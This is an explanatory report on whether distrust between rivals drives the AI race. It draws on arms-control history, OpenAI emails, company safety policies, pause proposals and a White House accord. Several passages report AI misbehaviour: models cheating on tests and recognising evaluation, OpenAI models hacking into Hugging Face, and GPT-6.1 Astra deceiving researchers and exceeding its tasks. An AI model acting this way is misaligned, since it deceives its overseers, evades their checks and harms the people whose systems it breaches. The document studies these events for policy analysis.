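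| Factory gates | Inspectors stayed outside one missile plant in each country and checked loads big enough to hold a banned missile |
| Satellites | Neither side could interfere with the other's; on request, a side had six hours to open the shelters of its mobile long-range missiles to view |

The factory rule was meant to stop the Soviet Union from secretly making banned missiles at its Votkinsk plant. The plant made a permitted long-range missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one, so production of the permitted missile could have hidden production of the other. The INF Treaty's total ban also made evidence easier to interpret, because a single missile outside the declared stocks proved a violation. Under a limit of, say, 200 missiles, inspectors who found one would still have had to count the rest.

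None of this required either government to think well of the other, but the rules were not the only cause. Gorbachev wanted to cut military spending and improve relations with the West, whereas earlier Soviet leaders had refused inspections on their territory. The protection also ended when the inspections did, in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, the two sides never agreed on how to settle the dispute, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

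The contrast with biological weapons suggests that inspection matters, since the same government broke a treaty that had no inspections and largely kept one that did. But part of the difference comes from the weapons themselves, because a missile is large and has few peaceful uses, while a laboratory that makes anthrax can look like one that makes vaccines. An AI model is even harder to inspect because its owner can copy it in minutes, so rules like those of the INF Treaty would probably have to start with chips and data centres.

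### Do these cases apply to AI?

Belfield chose the German bomb and the missile gap as memorable warnings, and does not claim they are typical. Governments have also underestimated their rivals. American officials expected the Soviet Union to need about a decade to build an atomic bomb, but it took four years. Races that a government had good reason to enter are less useful as warnings, so a list of famous cases can't show how often worst-case estimates are wrong.

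A mistaken fear may still have been sensible. In reply to Belfield, one reader argued that even a modest chance of a Nazi monopoly on atomic weapons justified the Manhattan Project, given what anyone knew at the time. Belfield agrees that the early decisions were defensible, but finds it more striking that the build-up continued in 1944 and 1961 after better information had arrived. Someone who weighed probabilities could have chosen to race in 1942, so that choice is much weaker evidence of worst-case reasoning than Groves's refusal in 1944 to accept a conclusion he thought was probably right.

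Researchers disagree about whether an arms race is the right comparison. Ord cautions that AI is not itself a weapon, that the world is not on the brink of total war, and that companies and universities may do much of the work. Rendall and colleagues add that the United States and China do not yet guard AI as closely as they guarded nuclear technology. The United States has even loosened some export controls, allowing Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues think past arms races help explain two dangers, that a rival will get ahead and that the contest will lead to war, but offer no precedent for a technology that could take control from whoever builds it.

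Grace instead compares that danger to several cities, each struggling to drag a huge wooden horse through its gates before its enemies drag in theirs. Nobody knows whether the horses hold treasure or enemy soldiers. The neighbours' hard pulling doesn't give a city a reason to want the biggest horse in its own square.

Weapons can hurt their makers too, as Sverdlovsk and Castle Bravo showed, but the damage in those cases was small enough for governments to carry on. If an AI failure could destroy everyone, including the developer, a developer that believes in the danger has a much stronger self-interested reason to be careful than Soviet officials had.

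The commercial value of AI, however, gives a company even more reason than Groves had to keep going after learning that its rival was never much of a threat. Bombs and missiles earned their governments no revenue, so stopping would have saved money, yet the programmes outlived the fears that had justified them. A company that stopped would lose sales, investors and staff.

The nuclear record also suggests that a lead may not give developers much time for safety work. Ord estimates that even with security as tight as that at Los Alamos, key ideas would reach rivals within about two months to two years. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* adds that spying probably makes competitors more hostile as well as narrowing the gap between them. Ord concludes that developers can't leave safety research until just before they build the most powerful systems, because by then their lead may be almost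 gone.

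## What companies have done about testing and release

General Groves explained in writing why he would not act on his own estimate that a German bomb was unlikely. AI executives seldom record their reasoning in this way, but OpenAI's founders left a partial record. Elon Musk, who co-founded and helped fund the company, later sued its chief executive, Sam Altman, over its change to a for-profit structure, and the case made years of private emails public. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these emails and others that OpenAI published during the dispute.

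### What OpenAI's founders feared

In May 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and suggested that "someone other than Google" should do it first. Google already owned DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory. In February 2016, Musk wrote that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". Three days later, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress". He thought its victory would be "really bad news" because he believed it wanted one mind to rule the world.

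The founders soon suspected one another as well. In September 2017, during negotiations over a for-profit company, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk that the structure he wanted could give him "unilateral absolute control" over AGI. They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship", and they didn't want to build a company in which Musk could create one. They also told Altman that they couldn't fully trust his judgement because they didn't understand what he wanted. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* traces Altman's rise to chief executive to this struggle. Hassabis is mentioned throughout the documents from the lawsuit, and PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified* quotes a warning in one of them of "a very low probability of a good future" unless someone slowed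 him down.

Some of what OpenAI's founders did fits the argument that suspicion pushes developers towards speed and secrecy. In December 2015, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to offer OpenAI's recruits far more money, and OpenAI raised salaries by $100,000 the day after its launch. A few weeks later, Sutskever argued that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, in case someone unscrupulous with enough hardware used its published work. Musk agreed. By July 2017, Sutskever wanted "an overwhelming hardware advantage".

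The emails give less support to the idea that suspicion leads developers to neglect safety. Brockman wrote in January 2018 that OpenAI should put more effort into controlling AI and that "we're not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race". He was writing to a donor he hoped to keep, so this may have been partly salesmanship.

The emails show that several founders distrusted what DeepMind would do with advanced AI, and that this distrust helped create a new frontier developer. An extra competitor can make an accident more likely, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but the founders feared an accident less than they feared the wrong person controlling an AI that worked perfectly.

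None of these messages amounts to maximin reasoning. Musk was weighing probabilities, since he thought DeepMind's chance of success would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years. His rule about overestimating competitors concerned their abilities rather than their intentions. Sutskever and Brockman admitted that they had also let the prospect of a financial return drive their decisions. Musk's colleagues depended on his donations, which gave them a reason to echo his fears. The public can read only the messages that the two sides and the court process brought out, all written years before OpenAI sold a chatbot.

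### What safety policies allow if a rival is careless

Frontier developers now explain some of their thinking about rivals in their safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with such policies. Eight, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, set conditions for halting development. Rivals can affect what each of these four requires of itself, though in different ways.

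| Company | Date of wording | How rivals matter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | April 2025 | It may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Its adoption of the framework's protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| Meta | In force in December 2025 | Its thresholds depend on whether its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe |
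| Anthropic | February 2026 | It promises to delay only if it has a clear lead or its close rivals are all careful |

OpenAI attached four conditions to its clause. The company must first confirm that the risks have changed, then announce the adjustment, judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and still keep its own safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the whole framework.

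GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, as a commitment to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic moved further by dropping that commitment in February 2026. It also added an appendix on competitors, listed in the contents of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026).

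The introduction to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, gives the reasoning. If one developer paused to make its models safe while others carried on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic says this has not happened yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. The change was less abrupt than it seemed. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who takes much of the responsibility for the change, points out that earlier versions had always warned that Anthropic might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

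The appendix commits Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving a model that can automate AI research or dramatically speed it up.

- **Anthropic is ahead.** It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will then delay until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
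- **Its rivals are careful.** It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case of that kind. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither covers a close race in which one competitor is careless or merely secretive. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in such cases.

OpenAI's clause therefore gives it no reason to relax when it doesn't know what a rival is doing, whereas Anthropic's promise to delay applies only if it does know. Anthropic would also find it hard to be sure about every rival. If it had three close rivals and was 90 per cent confident in each separately, it would be only 73 per cent confident in all three. One opaque company could be enough to remove the commitment, and this is the part of Anthropic's policy that comes closest to the suspicion argument.

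But Anthropic is planning for a danger it calls likely, not for the worst case, and it expects rivals to be careless rather than hostile. It also keeps some protections regardless of what others do, such as safeguards against helping people make chemical and biological weapons. Armstrong and colleagues' model predicts that a developer that fears only careless rivals will do this.

Rivals can also affect a company's safety policy less visibly, through the baseline it uses to measure danger. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a capability has to create a danger that didn't exist with the tools available in 2021 to count. Anthropic suggests the best AI models of 2023 as the baseline for one of its thresholds. Fixed dates prevent a rival's latest release from making a company's own model look harmless by comparison. Meta's test is whether its model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe.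 If Meta counts rivals' models as alternatives, each dangerous release elsewhere makes its own model less likely to meet that test.

Anthropic has publicly given several reasons for the change. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reported that the company told another outlet the reasons were "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Semafor noted that Google DeepMind's chief executive had expressed similar doubts about slowing down alone. All of these statements could reflect either fear of reckless rivals or fear of losing customers to them. Anthropic also had a practical reason, since it had found fixed lists of required controls too rigid for capabilities it couldn't foresee.

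One part of the new policy is hard to explain by commercial motives alone. If Anthropic defends going ahead partly by arguing that other companies' models are just as dangerous, it must set out what it knows about those companies and what it has done to encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. A company that only wanted an excuse would be unlikely to make it so laborious to use, unless it thought these requirements would lead customers and officials to trust the excuse more.

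### Shorter tests before release

In July 2026, a week after news of the Hugging Face breach, outside testers said that some of them had only days to study a model before its release, instead of the weeks they once had, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Several testers often had to share a single connection with a usage cap, so they couldn't run large tests in the time available.

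Suspicion of rivals could lead a company to hurry its tests for fear of being overtaken, and to restrict access to prevent leaks. But making testers share a connection does nothing to keep a model secret, so it looks more like the company was saving money or gave testing low priority.

Tests were getting shorter before this. In 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had significantly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI's framework from spring 2025 suggests two causes other than fear. Advances in reasoning allowed the company to improve models with less training, so it released them more often and wanted tests that could keep up. It was also confident in its models because its tests had so far found that even the most advanced ones couldn't pose severe risks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity.

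Frequent releases make testing time longer relative to a model's time on the market, even if nobody's opinion of a rival changes. A thorough test lasting six weeks would equal about 12 per cent of the time on the market for a model that its maker replaces after a year, and nearly 70 per cent for one replaced after two months. A company might shorten the test for this reason alone, although the frequent releases could themselves be a response to rivals.

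After the Hugging Face breach, confidence in the product was a much weaker excuse. In August, OpenAI also reported early signs that its next model, Astra, might have reached the highest danger level for cyberattacks in its framework. The shortage of time had become more serious because testing had become harder. Models increasingly cheated or recognised that they were being tested. The head of the testing company EquiStamp said that building a harder cybersecurity test would mean buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

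These accounts are limited evidence. The testers who spoke of having days instead of weeks to test did not say publicly which companies or models they meant, so outsiders cannot check whether access was shortest when a rival was about to launch. Testers have some interest in complaining because they want more access, but they also have a reason to keep quiet because companies give access voluntarily. Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, told Axios that "you have to stay on their good side."

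Less frequent testing can be more thorough. In 2024, Anthropic lengthened the interval between its comprehensive assessments from three months to six because it found that the shorter interval led teams to favour frequent tests over thorough ones. Under its current policy, Anthropic asks outside reviewers to comment within 30 days on its risk reports, which cover all its public models and some internal ones. These reviewers get more time than the testers had, but Anthropic publishes the reports every three to six months rather than with each release.

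Time before release may also be the wrong measure. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argues that a capable model with bad aims would do harm during training or internal tests, before any customer could use it. The Hugging Face breach happened this way, so a company that tests for a month before every launch could still start testing too late.

Even basic facts about companies' safety efforts can be hard to establish. The *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained, according to an updated account in *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026).

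### Claude Mythos and the August pause

Companies have sometimes held models back despite this pressure to release them. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but kept it from the general public because the model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their systems first.

Anthropic gave up sales by delaying, although it gained publicity for building such a powerful model. Ding found that public records don't settle whether OpenAI sped up in response. Still, the delay gave Anthropic's software partners only limited time. By August, OpenAI had a model that it thought might cross its highest threshold for cyberattacks, and it released GPT-6 Astra in September.

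Concern about misuse is the simplest explanation for the Mythos decision. It is compatible with self-interest, because a wave of attacks using Claude would have been disastrous for Anthropic's reputation. Suspicion of rivals is a poor explanation, because a company that assumed the worst of them would have been reluctant to tell them what it had achieved. Anthropic's promises about competitors did not oblige it to hold back either, since they apply to models that automate AI research, and the July version of its policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks.

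OpenAI showed restraint in August partly because its own rules required it. Its 2025 framework requires it to halt development of a model with critical cyber capabilities until it has specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the early evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face incident as the reasons for concern. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had paused two weeks of training intended to prepare models for release, and was keeping its largest planned run of that type on hold. Many other experiments would stay paused until they met a tougher security standard.

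The new monitoring also adds continuing computing overhead, which *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) puts at about 20 per cent. If the same work now takes 20 per cent more computing, OpenAI can do about a sixth less with the same chips. If this lasts for years, it will set the company back more than a two-week delay would.

A shortage of computing power may have made the pause easier to accept. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that OpenAI stopped taking new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan in September because Astra was using so much capacity. A company that can't serve all its customers loses less by pausing research, since it can use some of the research chips to earn money. But the training pause began before Astra's launch created this demand, so the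 shortage is a better explanation for later caution than for the original decision.

OpenAI began rewriting its framework just as a model approached the point at which the rules would constrain it, so the change can be read less generously. However, most of the old text dated from 2023, and the company was adding safeguards at the same time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, told reporters that the company also had to prepare for similar developments elsewhere, so in this case worry about what others might build was an argument for stronger defences.

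### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) summarised reports that the model had ignored instructions in tests, tried to deceive researchers and taken actions beyond its assigned tasks.

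OpenAI had expected to launch the model in October as a major improvement, especially at working without human help. It still had new models to sell, having released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more, Sol and Luna, the week before. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, so customers waited perhaps one or two months longer for an upgrade. A rival may have won some of those customers in the meantime. But showing that the rival exploited the delay would require evidence that it changed its plans, because a company that launched in October might have chosen the date long before.

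OpenAI's decision to shelve the model is evidence against the strongest form of the suspicion argument, because a developer convinced that its rivals would put any lead to the worst possible use would have found it hard to give up its best new product. But OpenAI could have had commercial reasons to shelve the model even if it trusted no one, since customers don't want an assistant that deceives them and opens their apps without permission. Suppose an immediate release would have earned 10 units more profit than waiting, but carried a 20 per cent chance of a public failure costing 80 units in lost customers, lawsuits and damage to a share listing. Waiting would have been better by 6 units on average, even for a company that cared only about profit.

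Politics may also have played a part. Two weeks earlier, amid wider talk of slowing AI development, Altman had said that the company's shift towards safety would have drawbacks but was worth making to maintain confidence in American AI companies (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for 'Pacing' AI Development*, 2026).

Cancelling a release delays a company's sales more than its progress in capability, because the company can keep studying a model it doesn't sell. Stopping training sets a company back further. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a statement of 30 November in which OpenAI said that it had paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models, and had lost ground to competitors by doing so. But OpenAI was also arguing for rules that would bind its rivals too, which gave it a reason to stress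 the loss.

### The pull of the market

In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of several trillion dollars. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that investors expected steady improvements to justify those prices, and that customers could switch to cheaper open-weight models. Goldman Sachs expected companies to spend more than $7 trillion on AI over five years, and a 10 per cent annual return on $7 trillion would be $700 billion. With so much money at stake, delay is expensive even for companies that trust their rivals.

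Investors don't always favour speed. Someone about to buy shares may worry more about a disaster than about a month's delay to a launch, and courts can make companies pay for harm. This may be why commercial pressure seems to have shortened outside testing, which few customers notice, but did not stop OpenAI from cancelling a model whose faults customers would have noticed immediately.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman describe AI development as a commercial, national and human matter. They write that commercial competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps to prevent a concentration of power. The last of these reasons echoes the fear of an "AGI dictatorship" from 2017, but it is now a reason to compete, which is also profitable.

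Release dates and policy documents can't show whether suspicion or commercial pressure made a company hurry, because either could. A better test would compare how a company responds to two equally capable rivals, one of which it trusts more. If suspicion matters, the company should shorten its tests more when the less trusted rival is about to launch, whereas market pressure alone should lead it to treat both launches alike. Researchers would need to know when testing began and ended, what the company knew about each rival at the time, and what its executives argued before deciding. Companies rarely publish any of this. The emails about OpenAI's founding became public about nine years later, through a lawsuit.

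## When rival companies proposed to slow down together

In 2026, the heads of several competing AI companies said they wanted the whole industry to slow down. If they meant it, and kept going only because they couldn't rely on one another, they were in the trust dilemma that the suspicion argument requires. The obstacles they named and what they did afterwards help show whether that was the case.

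### From Davos to the open letter

In January, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke together at Davos. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, Hassabis said that a slightly slower pace might be better for society but would require coordination. Amodei expected AI to surpass people at almost everything within a year or two, and said he wished it would take the five to ten years that Hassabis expected. When the moderator pointed out that he could just slow down, Amodei replied that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology at a similar pace, and that an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reported that Hassabis was asked in another session whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined, and said "I think so."

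Amodei was much less worried about Hassabis than about China. If the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, he said, the contest would be between him and Hassabis, "which I'm very confident that we can work out". He trusted Hassabis more than OpenAI's founders had in 2017, when they feared that Hassabis would create an "AGI dictatorship". But this trust was not enough to make Amodei slow down. China may have been the deciding factor, or Amodei may have found it easier to express confidence in Hassabis than to act on it.

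Axios reported that on 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Anthropic wanted developers, including itself, to prepare for a slowdown in case models began building their own successors, Stokel-Walker (2026) explained in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*. Claude was already writing more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's code.

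An open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" followed on 28 July. It drew 1,134 signatures on the first day from staff at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. They wanted to be able to slow down if it became necessary, but didn't ask for an immediate slowdown, as Nolan (2026) noted in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. OpenAI and Anthropic then endorsed the letter as companies, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

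The signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" prevented any one company from slowing down alone. That phrase covers both fear of a rival and the desire to beat it. One signatory, the OpenAI researcher Alex Zhao, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned more specifically that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks, which is close to the suspicion argument.

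### Nine hours in September

The calls became more urgent in early September. Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had made enough progress on controlling and monitoring AI to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Two days later, the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of racing towards self-improving superintelligence. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) described executives who felt they could not safely slow down alone and wanted someone else to restrain everyone.

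In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors. The second was that the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had behaved in ways that could be catastrophic in more capable systems. In 2023 he had thought a pause made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but he now believed researchers could use the extra time well.

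His plan had three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it keeps its commitments. Anthropic promised to do this whatever its rivals did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

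In *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, Berkowitz (2026) timed the replies to the essay. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote within about an hour that "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed an hour and a half later. Within nine hours of the essay's appearance, Hassabis had called its direction correct but said the details needed work. Musk and Altman had been fighting each other in court, but their hostility evidently didn't stop them from endorsing the same policy.

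By this point, executives and researchers had named four main obstacles to slowing down.

| Obstacle | Who named it | Would trust between American companies remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive pressure | Signatories of the July letter | Only in part, because they would still want to get ahead |
| China | Amodei, in January and September | No |
| Verification | Amodei | Largely at home, but not abroad |
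| Legal limits on coordination | Amodei | No, because they would still need the government's help |

Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging". He was probably thinking of antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, including agreements to hold back products. Companies that trusted each other completely could still break the law by agreeing to slow down, so the lack of a joint slowdown is weak evidence that they distrusted each other.

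Amodei also blamed commercial incentives for a "race to the bottom". In the Council on Foreign Relations interview *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, Connor Martin, a fellow there, said he thought Anthropic and OpenAI each wanted some assurance that the other wouldn't take advantage if it slowed down. But he also thought the stock market gave them a strong incentive to keep going, even if both sincerely wanted to stop. AI shares fell in the days after the essay.

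### The companies' critics

Much of the resistance came from people who distrusted all the frontier companies. *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* (Olson, 2026) calls this distrust the critical barrier to oversight. The investor Gavin Baker thought Amodei was sincere, but noted that the proposals would be good for Anthropic's business and said he didn't want "a few humans in control of intelligence". David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, and the venture capitalist Bill Gurley warned that a slowdown arranged by the leading companies could preserve their lead. Businesses that relied on cheap Chinese open-weight models also worried that a slowdown might lead the government to restrict those models.

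Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed with Amodei that commercial incentives could produce a race to the bottom, and for that reason doubted that the industry should be allowed to regulate itself. Karpf also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race.

The charge of self-interest has some force, because a company in the lead would gain from a rule that kept every company at its current level. This explains Anthropic's support better than Musk's, since his company was not ahead. Amodei later proposed applying the rules only to companies at or near the frontier, which would leave smaller ones free to catch up. But the rules would begin to apply to those companies just as they became a threat to the leaders.

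Distrust of the companies can also make it harder for them to trust each other. A joint slowdown needs inspectors whom every participant accepts, and even an honest inspector is of little use to a company that suspects it of favouring a rival. Amodei had suggested METR, but sceptics told Olson that its financial and personal ties to Anthropic would make it unacceptable to competitors.

Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they refused, everyone would know they had only wanted rules that protected them. But a refusal would not prove bad faith, because in a trust dilemma, a company that would gladly stop alongside its rivals may still refuse to stop before them.

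### An accord with no speed limit

The White House produced an agreement on 29 September, but it was about oversight rather than speed. President Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use.
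2. A separate internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and oversees repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The accord imposed no legal requirements, penalties or limits on speed, though it did not rule out later laws. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that he was also considering a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

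Even if every company followed the accord, they would learn little from it about whether their rivals had slowed down. Its auditors were to judge whether safety controls worked, not how quickly capabilities were growing. Gan's model also implied that the accord would not change the speed of the race.

Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, found little sign of restraint elsewhere that day. OpenAI introduced a range of products that could act more independently, including a personal assistant. While Altman was presenting, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is right, the kind of internal controls the accord relies on can fail because managers ignore them. Amodei signed the accord but told reporters it was only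 "a start".

### Did anyone slow down?

The best public data on the speed of progress come from OpenAI, which in November published the pretraining loss of 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the first and usually longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A lower loss means better predictions. OpenAI measured the loss on a fixed sample of its own code that the models had not seen.

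In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

This acceleration can't show how OpenAI responded to the September statements, because it began in February. The chart also dates each model by its release, and the LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months. If those estimates are right, any model of that size released before METR published its analysis on 24 November began pretraining before Amodei's essay appeared. A slowdown that started in September would show up in mid-December at the earliest.

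The cause of the acceleration is also uncertain. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up its pretraining, and its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as the result of two years of research arriving at once. According to gw, OpenAI may have solved its pretraining problems and then caught up. AI assistance may also have contributed. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. A company can therefore speed up without fearing its rivals more or being more eager to beat them.

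Companies' decisions about particular models are clearer evidence of restraint. OpenAI paused some training in August and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, but it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model from November until at least January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to secure the model's weights and to make the model pursue its makers' aims more reliably. No incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

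Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*. It had moved dozens of technical staff from improving capabilities to safety and security, and more than 100 others were to follow. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company had found and fixed over 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent that morning, so investors don't seem to have objected to the delay, although other news may have affected the price.

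Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advanced the frontier, it would not use that model to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considered this hopelessly inadequate. Even if AI needed six more generations to escape human control, and all progress stopped during each wait, the policy would delay that escape by only 84 days. The actual delay would be shorter, because Anthropic could keep using its older models for the same research.

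The companies did become more open about their progress. In a passage quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's loss figures would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand", but thought shared safety measures were more urgent. On 4 December, Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied with his own company's figures, writing in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that he was "responding in kind". This is the opposite of what the suspicion argument predicts, since one developer disclosed a secret and its closest rival did the same. Both sets of figures showed progress, however, so each company also had something to advertise.

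Pachocki had proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, each promising not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. But loss measures only pretraining, so a company could stay within a loss limit and still improve its models greatly in the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches them to solve problems and write code.

### Would they hold back if their rivals did?

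Companies in a prisoner's dilemma should also welcome a rule that binds them all, so a company's support for such a rule doesn't show which game it is in. A better test is whether a company would hold back voluntarily once it knew its rivals were holding back. No company faced that choice in 2026. Hassabis was asked about a hypothetical pause that everyone had already joined, and the letter's signatories wanted the government to help build the tools for a pause.

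The September statements were also easy to make. With congressional elections 51 days away and legislators demanding action, Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a harsher crackdown. A company that intended to keep racing had as much reason to make such a statement as one that wanted to stop. In Baliga and Sjöström's model of arms races, friendly messages are informative partly because fairly tough players refuse to send them. The heads of all four leading companies sent much the same message on the same day, so none of them learned much about which of the others would cheat.

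Anthropic's training delay is better evidence, because the company gave up six weeks without a promise from any rival to do the same. A developer that assumed the worst about its competitors would probably not have done that in such a close race. But Anthropic partly wanted the time to protect its model's weights from theft, so distrust of outsiders may have been a reason to slow down. The company also made the delay public only at the end of November, when pretraining should already have started, so its rivals had little chance to respond before December.

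In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed a law that would initially make every frontier company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait on its own, and the gap gives some idea of how much competition still matters. Fear of a reckless rival could explain the difference, but so could fear of losing customers to a careful one.

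Even if American companies trusted each other, they could slow down only to a limited extent. Amodei wrote in September that Chinese projects would pull ahead if American companies slowed by more than their lead over China. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that this lead is rarely more than six to twelve months. Yet Amodei had hoped that slowing down would give safety research "even an extra year or two". By his figures, American companies could not safely gain that much time unless China also slowed down or their lead grew.

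## Suspicion between the United States and China

Amodei's warning that China would pull ahead assumes that Chinese developers would not slow down if American developers did. American officials and companies often describe China as determined to build the most powerful AI first. China's public statements are mostly about using AI in industry, and specialists disagree about what its government is trying to do.

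### What Washington says and does

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" that would be "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as Rendall and colleagues report.

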